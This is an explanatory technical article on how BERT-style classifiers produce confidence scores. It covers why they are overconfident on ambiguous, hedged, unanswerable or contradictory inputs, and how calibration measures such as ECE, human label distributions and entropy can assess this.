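# Overconfidence of BERT-style classifiers on ambiguous, hedged, unanswerable and contradictory inputs, and how to measure it

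## How a classifier produces a confidence score

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that Google researchers introduced in 2018. It is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not generate text. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa are later encoders of the same family. To build an encoder classifier, developers add a small output layer to such a network and train both together on labelled examples. The classifier gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative". It computes a probability for every label, and people usually treat the largest one as its confidence.

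Software often acts on the confidence score. A moderation system might block a message at 0.95 and pass it to a human reviewer at 0.6. This works only if confidence drops when the input doesn't clearly support a label. Such inputs are common in ordinary text and include sentences with two readings, claims softened by "might" or "probably", questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, and statements that contradict themselves. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its rate of correct answers or, where no label is correct, higher than the input justifies.

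Large generative models have not replaced these classifiers. A survey, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), still recommends encoder-only models for bounded tasks with labelled training data. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes compact encoders that screen large language model traffic for unsafe content and personal data.

### From a sentence to a probability

A classifier might be used to label the sentence "The service was excellent" as positive, neutral or negative. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, each token starts with a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself,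 one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair.

Twelve layers then revise the vectors. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens on both sides, in proportions that the network computes separately for each input. This produces contextual vectors, so "bank" has different numbers beside "river" than beside "account". The output layer uses only the classification token's final vector. It holds 768 weights for each label, multiplies them by the numbers in that vector and adds the products to get one raw score per label, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative.

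Suppose the three logits are 4, 0 and −1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of label k and K is the number of labels. The exponentials of 4, 0 and −1 are about 54.60, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 55.97. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The classifier returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.976.

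The formula depends only on the differences between logits, so 104, 100 and 99 would give the same probabilities as 4, 0 and −1. The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the fixed labels, even if the input is a cake recipe or a string of random letters. The classifier cannot output "none of these" unless the developer has made it a label. The closest it can come is one third for each label, which is also the natural output for a relevant sentence that fits all three labels equally well. With two labels, confidence cannot fall below 0.5.

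The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia text and trained the network to predict them. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts all the weights on labelled examples of the task. The fine-tuning loss keeps shrinking as the probability the model assigns to the given label approaches 1, which is one source of high confidence.

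Developers can soften the probabilities afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 0 and −1 become 2, 0 and −0.5, and the probabilities become about 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. "Positive" still has the highest probability, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that a higher temperature means higher entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the labels. The probabilities approach an even split as T grows, and the leading label's probability approaches 1 as T nears zero. Developers can also apply temperature scaling without the logits. For T = 2, they can take the square roots of the original probabilities, 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, and rescale them to sum to 1.

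The usual way to choose T is to find the value that gives the correct labels of held-out examples the highest likelihood. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) reports a fitted temperature of about 2.15 for a detector of AI-written text built on ModernBERT, a recent encoder. This temperature turns a raw 0.99 into roughly 0.89. The detector was trained more for good ranking than for accurate probabilities, so the size of the correction may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and with a small held-out set this makes overconfidence worse.

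### The tasks and the difficult inputs

Most experiments on this subject use a few public datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the classifier labels positive or negative. BERT-base gets 93.5% of them right. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier labels how a hypothesis relates to a premise. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" follows (entailment), "The man is asleep" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The man is famous" neither follows nor conflicts (neutral). The premises in SNLI are image captions, while those in MNLI come from several genres of speech and writing. BERT-base scores 84.6% on MNLI.

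SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, which crowdworkers wrote to resemble answerable ones. Devlin and colleagues made "no answer" a possible output with its own score. Their system returns a passage only if the passage's score exceeds the no-answer score by a margin, which they tuned on development data. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a study of uncertainty in BERT-type classifiers, reduces the task to a choice between two labels, answerable and unanswerable.

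Each question in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, offers four possible continuations of a sentence. BERT scores each continuation separately, then applies the softmax across the four scores. The resulting confidence is purely comparative, so a poor continuation can receive nearly all the probability because the other three are worse. HellaSWAG is a harder successor with wrong options selected to fool pretrained models.

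An ambiguous input for a sentiment classifier would be "The film was unbelievable", which could be praise or complaint. "The drug might reduce pain" is hedged. The question "Who designed the bridge?" is unanswerable from a passage that says only that the bridge opened in 1932. "The patient is healthy and dying" contradicts itself, and Hossain and colleagues use that pairing of words in one of their probes.

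### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many predictions. If it makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.7, about 70 of them are right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = q) = q for every q. Researchers usually summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by bin size.

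Calibration is defined over a collection of predictions, so a single sentence with a confidence of 0.97 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. The definition also has no meaning for an input without a correct label. The overall ECE can be low even when the classifier is poorly calibrated on a small group of inputs. Suppose a test of 1,000 sentences contains 20 ambiguous ones, and the classifier gives each of those a confidence of 0.97 but gets half of them wrong. Those 20 sentences can add at most about one percentage point to the ECE.

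Researchers divide the causes of low confidence into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input or its labelling, and more training data would not remove it. For example, "The film was unbelievable" stays ambiguous however many reviews the developer collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as with a review in a dialect missing from the training data, and more data could reduce it. The softmax output does not separate the two. Monte Carlo dropout mainly estimates epistemic uncertainty. It runs the model several times with random units switched off and averages or compares the outputs.

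Authors do not always agree on which uncertainty counts as epistemic. Hossain and colleagues write that epistemic effects dominate under semantic ambiguity. That fits a sentence whose context settles the meaning, since a better-trained model would get it right, but it fits poorly when two readings are both open, because more training would not rule either out.

### What measurements on ordinary and shifted data found

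Neural networks already had a reputation for overconfidence when BERT appeared. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which made temperature scaling popular, had reported that calibration could get worse even while classification error fell. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) asked whether this held for BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model five times on each of three datasets, using different random starts, and tested it on new items from the same dataset and on a second dataset for the same task. The second test involves distribution shift, meaning that the test data differ in kind from the training data. The tasks were NLI, multiple choice and paraphrase detection. For paraphrase detection, they trained on question pairs from Quora and used sentence pairs from Twitter as the shifted test. The table gives their results before any correction,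 with accuracy in per cent and ECE in percentage points.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT accuracy | BERT ECE | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.04 | 2.54 | 91.23 | 1.93 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 73.52 | 7.03 | 78.79 | 3.62 |
| Quora pairs | Quora pairs | 90.27 | 2.71 | 91.11 | 2.33 |
| Quora pairs | Twitter pairs | 87.63 | 8.51 | 86.72 | 9.55 |
| SWAG | SWAG | 79.40 | 2.49 | 82.45 | 1.76 |
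| SWAG | HellaSWAG | 34.48 | 12.62 | 41.68 | 11.93 |

On familiar data, both models had calibration errors of less than three points, which led Desai and Durrett to call them calibrated without further treatment. Under shift, the error rose in every row. On the Twitter data, BERT lost less than three points of accuracy, but its calibration error roughly tripled. Older models without pretraining mostly did worse under shift, and one reached an ECE of 40.37 on HellaSWAG.

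BERT's confidence did fall substantially on the harder HellaSWAG items, though its accuracy fell further. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so BERT's average confidence was at most about 47% on HellaSWAG, compared with at least 76% on SWAG.

A temperature fitted on familiar data helped in some of these cases. It cut BERT's calibration error on MNLI from 7.03 to 3.61 but slightly raised its error on HellaSWAG, to 12.83. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, and a developer who has only SWAG data cannot find the HellaSWAG temperature. Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among the other labels. This cut RoBERTa's error on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 but raised its error on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81.

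Desai and Durrett tested two pretrained models of about the same size. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared five (BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa), each in a base and a large version, on sentiment, NLI and multiple choice. All five were less well calibrated on shifted data. ELECTRA had the lowest error or close to it throughout, while XLNet deteriorated most under shift. BERT came last on familiar data. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the other four benefited from larger pretraining corpora, but their pretraining methods also differ from BERT's, and the researchers could not retrain the models to separate the causes.

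The large versions were slightly worse calibrated than the base versions on familiar data, except on multiple choice, but better calibrated on shifted data. Choosing an encoder by its calibration on a standard test set could therefore mean choosing the worse-calibrated one for unfamiliar text.

Other work attributes more of the miscalibration to fine-tuning. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that RoBERTa-base is well calibrated at predicting hidden words before any fine-tuning, and argues that ordinary fine-tuning loses some of that calibration. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, summarise the later literature as showing that fine-tuning makes miscalibration worse. This is compatible with the low figures of 2020, because Desai and Durrett compared fine-tuned BERT with models that had no pretraining, not with BERT before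 fine-tuning.

Recent ECE figures can look much worse than the early ones. Hossain and colleagues measured an ECE of 18.7 points for BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0 answerability, 8.2 on MNLI and 5.3 on SST-2, all on data similar to the training data. But their model reached only about 72% accuracy on MNLI, compared with the 84.6% that Devlin and colleagues reported for the same architecture, so part of the ECE probably reflects a weaker fine-tuned model. The model did better on MNLI genres outside the training data, where its accuracy rose to about 75% and its ECE fell to 5.6 points.

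## Deciding what the classifier should output on each kind of input

The calibration errors reported so far compare each prediction with one stored label. That comparison doesn't make sense when a sentence has two readings or a question has no answer, so a tester first has to decide what the classifier should output. The right output depends on the text, the available labels and the instructions that define them, so a confidence of 0.98 can be correct for one ambiguous sentence and a mistake for another.

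The table gives targets for some simple cases. An arrow separates an NLI premise from its hypothesis.

| Input | Available labels | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "The film was unbelievable" | Positive, negative | A split that matches how readers take the sentence |
| "The bank closed" | Positive, neutral, negative | High confidence in "neutral", if neither reading expresses an opinion |
| "He might have left" → "He left" | The three NLI labels | High confidence in "neutral" |
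| "Who designed the bridge?", with a passage that gives only the opening date | Four names and "no answer" | High confidence in "no answer" |
| The same question and passage | Four names | An even spread, or abstention |
| "The shop is open" → "The shop is closed" | The three NLI labels | High confidence in "contradiction" |
| "The shop is open and not open" → "The owner is tall" | The three NLI labels | No single correct label, so abstention |

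### Ambiguous and hedged text

Each reading of an ambiguous sentence should contribute its label in proportion to how many readers adopt that reading:

p(label k) = Σ_r P(reading r) × P(label k | reading r)

If 70% of readers take "The film was unbelievable" as praise and 30% as a complaint, the target is 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, rather than 0.5 for each. Context changes the target. If the sentence followed "I asked for my money back", nearly everyone would read it as a complaint, and high confidence in "negative" would be correct.

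Ambiguity should not lower confidence when every reading leads to the same label. "The bank closed" can mean that the bank shut for the day or that it went out of business. If the instructions ask for the writer's attitude, both readings are neutral, so the target probability for neutral is 1. If the instructions count bad news as negative, the first reading is neutral and the second is negative, so the target is split between those labels. In NLI, whether the readings share a label depends on the hypothesis. "The bank stopped serving customers" follows from both readings, while "The bank went out of business" follows from one and is neutral on the other. A tester who treats every confident output on an ambiguous sentence as overconfidence will count correct answers as errors.

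A hedge expresses the speaker's doubt about the world, whereas the classifier's confidence should reflect doubt about the label. The premise "He might have left" leaves open whether he left, so the correct label for the hypothesis "He left" is neutral. A classifier that returns "neutral" with a confidence of 0.98 has handled the hedge correctly. Giving 0.5 to entailment and 0.5 to neutral would be wrong, because the speaker's doubt does not make the label uncertain.

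People can be unsure of a fact and still agree on the label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an item from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. The premise describes a young girl playing with a Slinky, and the hypothesis is "The girl is five years old." Nobody can tell her age from the premise, and all 100 annotators chose neutral.

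"Probably" is harder to label than "might" because the label depends on the definition of entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, contrast two definitions. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. "He probably left" can be true in a world where he stayed, so "He left" is neutral. Under an informal definition from 2006, which NLP researchers have mostly followed, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. "He probably left" could then entail "He left". The ChaosNLI instructions described the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither", which again favours neutral. A tester who builds hedged items therefore has to check which definition the training data followed.

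The reverse pair, "He left" → "He might have left", is also open to dispute. Logically it is an entailment, because whatever happened was possible. But people usually say "might" when they don't know, so some readers will reject the inference. Reporting verbs cause similar disputes. For one pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed about whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true. In these cases the correct label is itself uncertain, so the classifier should be less confident.

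In sentiment analysis, a hedge often weakens an opinion without changing its direction. "The film is probably worth seeing" is mild praise. If the only labels are positive and negative and almost every reader would choose positive, the classifier should predict positive with high confidence.

### Unanswerable and contradictory text

An unanswerable question has a correct label if the developer has provided one. In SQuAD 2.0, that label is "no answer", and a classifier that gives "no answer" low confidence on such a question is underconfident. Other questions are not clearly answerable or unanswerable. Suppose the passage names the engineer who built a bridge and the question asks who designed it. Some readers would accept the engineer's name and others would say the passage doesn't answer the question, so the target divides the probability between the name and "no answer".

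If the classifier has no "no answer" label, every output it can give for an unanswerable question is wrong, so the tester has to choose a convention. An even spread, such as 0.25 for each of four names, favours none of them, but it looks the same as the output for a question with four equally good answers. Because of this overlap, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) recommends using the probabilities to represent differences between human readers, and suggests a separate component to predict the model's own errors. The system could then abstain on an unanswerable question whatever its softmax output.

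The correct output for contradictory text depends on where the contradiction is. If the hypothesis conflicts with the premise, the correct label is "contradiction" and confidence should be high. The same is true if the premise is consistent but the hypothesis contradicts itself, as with the premise "The shop is open" and the hypothesis "The shop is open and not open", because that hypothesis cannot be true under any circumstances.

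Under the formal definition of entailment, a premise that contradicts itself entails every hypothesis. Entailment requires the hypothesis to be true in every world where the premise is true. "The shop is open and not open" is true in no possible world, so there can be no counterexample, and the premise entails both "The owner is tall" and "The owner is not tall". If contradiction means that the hypothesis is false in every world where the premise is true, the premise also contradicts both hypotheses. Entailment and contradiction are then equally correct, and a classifier that must choose one has no basis for the choice.

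Ordinary readers are more likely to reject an item whose premise contradicts itself. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski told their raters to assume that the premise was true, which is impossible for such an item, but they also provided a box marked "Does Not Make Sense". They discarded the responses that used this box before analysing the ratings, so their data can't supply a target for inconsistent premises. A developer could add "does not make sense" as a label and expect the classifier to choose it with high confidence. If the classifier has only the three usual labels, abstention is the most defensible target.

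Apparent contradictions in everyday language often have a consistent reading. "The patient is healthy and dying" could describe someone in good health apart from a fatal injury. "The film was wonderful and I hated every minute" might come from a viewer who admired a harrowing film. A sentiment classifier with a "mixed" label could reasonably give the film sentence that label with high confidence. If the only labels are positive and negative, the target again depends on how readers divide between them.

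### Measuring how readers divide

Several of these targets depend on the share of annotators who choose each label. Those shares are worth measuring only if they are stable. If the disagreement came from carelessness, a new group of annotators would produce a different split, and there would be no reason to make a classifier match the original one.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 100 premise–hypothesis pairs from each of five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each pair on a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), with 0 for a hypothesis that the premise leaves open. The researchers removed 14 raters whose answers correlated poorly with other people's and 37 who gave too few usable ratings. They kept 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

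Random errors around one true value should produce a single hump of ratings, while two groups with different interpretations should produce two. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several curves to the rest, and checked how well each model predicted the ten. A single curve was enough for most pairs. In 20% of pairs, however, the mixture gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. Averaging the ratings for those pairs would hide a reproducible split.

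In two studies, giving annotators more context did not clearly reduce their disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared judgements of single words, sentences and whole paragraphs, and found that the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They call this result exploratory, since longer texts take more effort to judge and tired raters may be less consistent. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, by Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), five annotators judged each of 225 SNLI hypotheses against a caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. The photograph reduced disagreement on 63 items and increased it on 85, with no clear change on average.

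*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. It includes 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, all of which three of the five original annotators had agreed on. The other 1,532 came from αNLI, where annotators choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

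Because Nie and colleagues expected disagreement, they couldn't use it to spot careless workers. Instead, they built a set of easy check items on which more than 95% of annotators had agreed. Candidates for the SNLI and MNLI work had to label five of these correctly, and about 40% failed. Those who passed labelled another 10 to 12 as training. During the real work, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who got four in a row wrong.

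With 100 labels, the most common label differed from the original in 25% of SNLI items and 32% of MNLI items. For example, three of the five original annotators said that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Changes like this are not surprising when the original label comes from only five votes. If 60% of all readers would choose entailment and 40% neutral, most of a random group of five would choose neutral about 32% of the time.

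Annotators stayed divided on some items. The premise "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", paired with "The woman is sewing", received 35 votes for entailment, 31 for neutral and 34 for contradiction. Neither sentence contains an obviously ambiguous word. Annotators may have differed over whether working a loom counts as sewing.

To check that such splits were stable, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of annotators label a sample of the items, again collecting 100 labels per item. The two groups had the same majority label for 94% of the sampled SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Their label distributions were also much closer to each other than any tested model's probabilities were to the human distribution.

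ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI items were chosen because annotators disagreed on them, so they don't show how common disagreement is in those datasets. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

### The argument against calibrating to the majority

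Baan, Aziz and colleagues used ChaosNLI to argue that the usual calibration test, expected calibration error (ECE), is misleading when people disagree. They imagined a classifier that copies the human label distribution perfectly. If 60 of 100 people choose entailment and 40 choose neutral, it outputs 0.6 and 0.4. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy against the majority is 100%. But its confidence on this item is only 0.6, and ECE counts the difference as underconfidence. To get a perfect score, the classifier would have to report a confidence of 1 on every item, which would hide the disagreement.

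On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the classifier that matched the human label distributions exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03 but brought its probabilities only slightly closer to the human ones. Baan, Aziz and colleagues propose comparing each output with the human distribution for the same item, measuring whether the probabilities match, whether the labels are in the same order, and whether the model is as uncertain as the annotators.

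In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism but keep ECE. They replace the majority label with one drawn at random from the human distribution, and average the resulting ECE over 100 draws. The classifier that outputs 0.6 for entailment is then right about 60% of the time. A classifier that matched the human distribution exactly would have no calibration error apart from sampling noise.

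Tao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa on MNLI and scored them in this way on the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Before any correction, the ECE was 27.8 points for RoBERTa and 36.0 for DeBERTa. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced it to 10.6 and 11.6, and fitting the temperature to the human distributions reduced it to 3.2 and 3.5. One randomly chosen human label per item worked about as well as all 100, because individual choices average out over many items. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by keeping a single annotator's answer for each calibration item instead of taking a vote.

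This answers the objection to majority labels, but ECE still pools items with the same confidence. Suppose 90% of people agree on one item and 50% on another, and the classifier reports 0.7 for both. Over many such pairs, the errors would cancel and the ECE would be zero, even though the classifier was underconfident on the first item in each pair and overconfident on the second. Comparing the classifier's confidence with human agreement on each item would catch both errors.

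### Mistakes and genuine differences

Human label distributions also contain mistakes. An annotator may misread a sentence or click the wrong button, and a classifier that matched the distribution exactly would reproduce those errors. The easy check items in ChaosNLI screen out many careless workers, but they can't be used to detect mistakes on items where several labels are plausible.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to review their own decisions. Four people labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each one supported its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had proposed it still accepted their own explanation.

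By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of variation remained. When the researchers kept only labels with an explanation that a majority of the other annotators accepted, the average fell to 1.28. The review was not fully independent because the annotators saw their colleagues' arguments, and a good argument may have changed their minds about a label that was reasonable to begin with.

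The two tests can give different results for the same label. In one item, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator chose contradiction and later rejected that choice, so the label is an error by the annotator's own judgement. It is still valid by peer judgement, because two of the other three annotators found the explanation for it convincing.

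In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data statistically. The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, though this figure is partly circular because ambiguity was measured from the annotations themselves. The odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items, and people mostly stood by their choices on these items even when others disagreed. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement better than random error around one correct answer does, though they describe this as evidence and not proof. With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could strongly affect the result.

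Error also seems to explain only part of the disagreement in other kinds of data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people compared AI-written answers. They disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the study attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure annotation error. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether large language models can take over some of the checking in NLI by generating explanations and judging whether they are valid.

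Even a label distribution without errors doesn't show how unsure each annotator was. Riedler and colleagues asked annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence in caption judgments averaged 5.39 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items that split three to two, so annotators who disagreed were still fairly sure of their own answers on average. A target of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore predicts how a population will divide, but doesn't necessarily mean that any one reader is unsure.

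Forcing annotators to choose a label can also hide their uncertainty. In ChaosNLI, uncertain annotators were told to pick the best category. Weber-Genzel and colleagues allowed "I don't know" and received 331 such answers alongside 1,933 labels with explanations. A developer who wants the classifier to abstain where people would needs data from annotators who had that option.

Whether to use the distribution of human labels depends on what the labels are for. Baan and colleagues (2024) refer to a distinction between annotation that records people's varied beliefs and annotation that enforces one consistent rule. A moderation team with a detailed written policy may want one correct label per message, in which case labels that depart from the policy are errors. A developer who wants to predict how the public will read a message should use the distribution, preferably from annotators who resemble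 that public.

Testers can't get these distributions from the wording alone. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, examined the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI for negation, quantifiers such as "most", and related features. These features explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement. In one of the most divided examples Choi gives, the hypothesis contains none of the words the study counted as likely triggers. The premise is that tourist offices "can be very helpful", and the hypothesis is that some are very unhelpful. 25 people chose entailment, 26 chose contradiction and 49 chose neutral.

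## Choosing a measure when some inputs have no correct label

When readers disagree about an input's label, the tester can use the distribution of human labels as the target. A realistic test set also contains inputs with one correct label and inputs with none, and no single measure suits all three kinds. The tester has to choose how to score each input, for example by confidence, and how to summarise the scores over many inputs, for example with expected calibration error (ECE).

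### Scores for a single input

Confidence is the largest label probability, so it ignores how the classifier divides the rest. The margin compares the two leading labels:

margin = largest probability − second-largest probability

Entropy uses the whole output:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the probability of label k, and a label with zero probability adds nothing to the entropy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K labels have equal probability. That maximum is 0.69 nats for two labels and 1.10 for three.

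Confidence, margin and entropy can rank inputs differently. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a confidence of 0.5. The first has the smaller margin (0 compared with 0.25), which makes it more uncertain by that score, but the second has the higher entropy (1.04 nats compared with 0.69). The margin is therefore better for finding sentences with two competing labels, and entropy is better for finding inputs that fit no label. With only two labels, all three scores rank inputs the same way, because the margin and the entropy depend entirely on the confidence.

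Mutual information needs several outputs for the same input, which Monte Carlo dropout can supply. If M passes produce the outputs p_1 to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

This is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the separate outputs. It is zero when every pass gives the same probabilities, and it grows as the passes disagree more.

The formula averages probabilities, but some systems, such as that of Hossain and colleagues, average the logits of their passes and then apply the softmax. The two methods can give very different confidences. Suppose there are two labels, and the first label's logit is 10 higher than the second's in one pass and 1 lower in another. Averaging the logits gives a difference of 4.5 and a confidence of 0.99 in the first label. Averaging that label's probabilities, 1.00 and 0.27, gives 0.63. A confidence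 from dropout is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which average they took.

### What expected calibration error hides

In symbols, ECE is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in confidence bin b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the average confidence in the bin. For example, a classifier makes ten predictions, six with a confidence of 0.95 and four with 0.65. Four of the six are right, so the accuracy in that bin is 0.667 and the gap is 0.283. Three of the other four are right, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.283 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.21.

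This classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. ECE adds the absolute values of the two gaps, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. A tester interested in overconfidence should also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.83 − 0.70 = 0.13 here.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Xiao and colleagues used 10 bins and Hossain and colleagues used 15. Either choice keeps the two groups in the example apart, but a single bin from 0.5 to 1 would merge them and lower the ECE to 0.13. Narrow bins each contain few predictions, which can produce a gap even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. For example, ten predictions at 0.95 can have an accuracy of 0.9 or 1 but not 0.95, so their gap is at least 0.05.

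ECE also measures calibration only for the label with the highest probability. Baan, Aziz and colleagues contrast it with a stricter definition of calibration that covers every label. Among all inputs that receive the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the three labels should be correct 90%, 7% and 3% of the time. This is hard to check because few inputs receive exactly the same probabilities.

Overconfidence on a small group of inputs may not show up in the ECE at all, even when the bins are large. Suppose a classifier gives all 1,000 items in a test set a confidence of 0.95. 900 items are clear, and it gets 875 of them right. The other 100 are ambiguous but still have a correct label, and it gets 75 right. Its overall accuracy is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, so the ECE is zero. Yet its confidence on the ambiguous items is 20 percentage points too high. It gets 20 fewer ambiguous items right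 than its confidence implies, but 20 more clear ones, so the errors cancel.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the general form of this problem grouping loss, and constructs accurate, calibrated classifiers with high grouping loss. Finer bins can't reveal it here because all the items have the same confidence. The tester has to mark the ambiguous items in advance, include enough of them, and compare confidence with accuracy on them separately. With 100 ambiguous items and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so a 20-point gap is clear evidence of overconfidence. With 20 items, the margin is about 19 points.

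### Measures that do not need a correct label

If no label is correct, accuracy is undefined, and so is ECE. The tester can instead compare the classifier's confidence with 1/K, where K is the number of labels and 1/K is the confidence of an even spread. Computing ECE with randomly chosen labels makes the same comparison, because expected accuracy is then 1/K whatever the classifier does. Counting every output as wrong works less well, because ECE then equals the average confidence. A three-label classifier that spread its probability evenly would have an ECE of 0.33, although an even spread is the best output available to it.

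The table lists this measure and four others. Each suits a different kind of test.

| What the tester has | Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that fit no label, and no option to abstain | Mean confidence minus 1/K | 0 |
| Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect | Change in confidence within each pair | The change that the two targets imply |
| Many human labels for each input | Distance from the human label distribution | 0, apart from sampling noise |
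| Problem inputs that should get lower confidence, and normal inputs | Area under the ROC curve | 1 |
| A classifier that may abstain | Risk-coverage curve | Few errors at high coverage |

**Mean confidence minus 1/K** measures how far a classifier's confidence is above an even spread over its K labels. A three-label classifier with a mean confidence of 0.88 on random strings of letters scores 0.55. Subtracting 1/K matters when label sets differ in size, because a confidence of 0.6 is only 0.10 above the minimum with two labels but 0.35 above it with four. A classifier that is unsure about everything would do well on this measure, so the tester should also report its mean confidence on ordinary inputs. The measure is unsuitable for any input that has a suitable label, such as a hedged premise whose correct label is neutral.

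**Change within pairs.** The two texts in a matched pair have nearly the same topic, length and vocabulary, so a change in the score probably comes from the edit. Hossain and colleagues added negation to sentences and measured the changes in margin and entropy, because negation can change the correct label and the original label may then be no use for checking accuracy.

The tester has to decide whether to track the largest probability or the probability of the original label. If the output goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the largest probability stays the same, but the original label's probability falls by 0.8. Small changes near 1 can also be misleading, since a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 raises the odds against the leading label tenfold. An average over pairs can hide opposite movements, so the share of pairs in which confidence fell is also worth reporting. Even a consistent fall does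 not rule out overconfidence, since a classifier could go from 0.99 to 0.94 on a sentence that divides readers equally.

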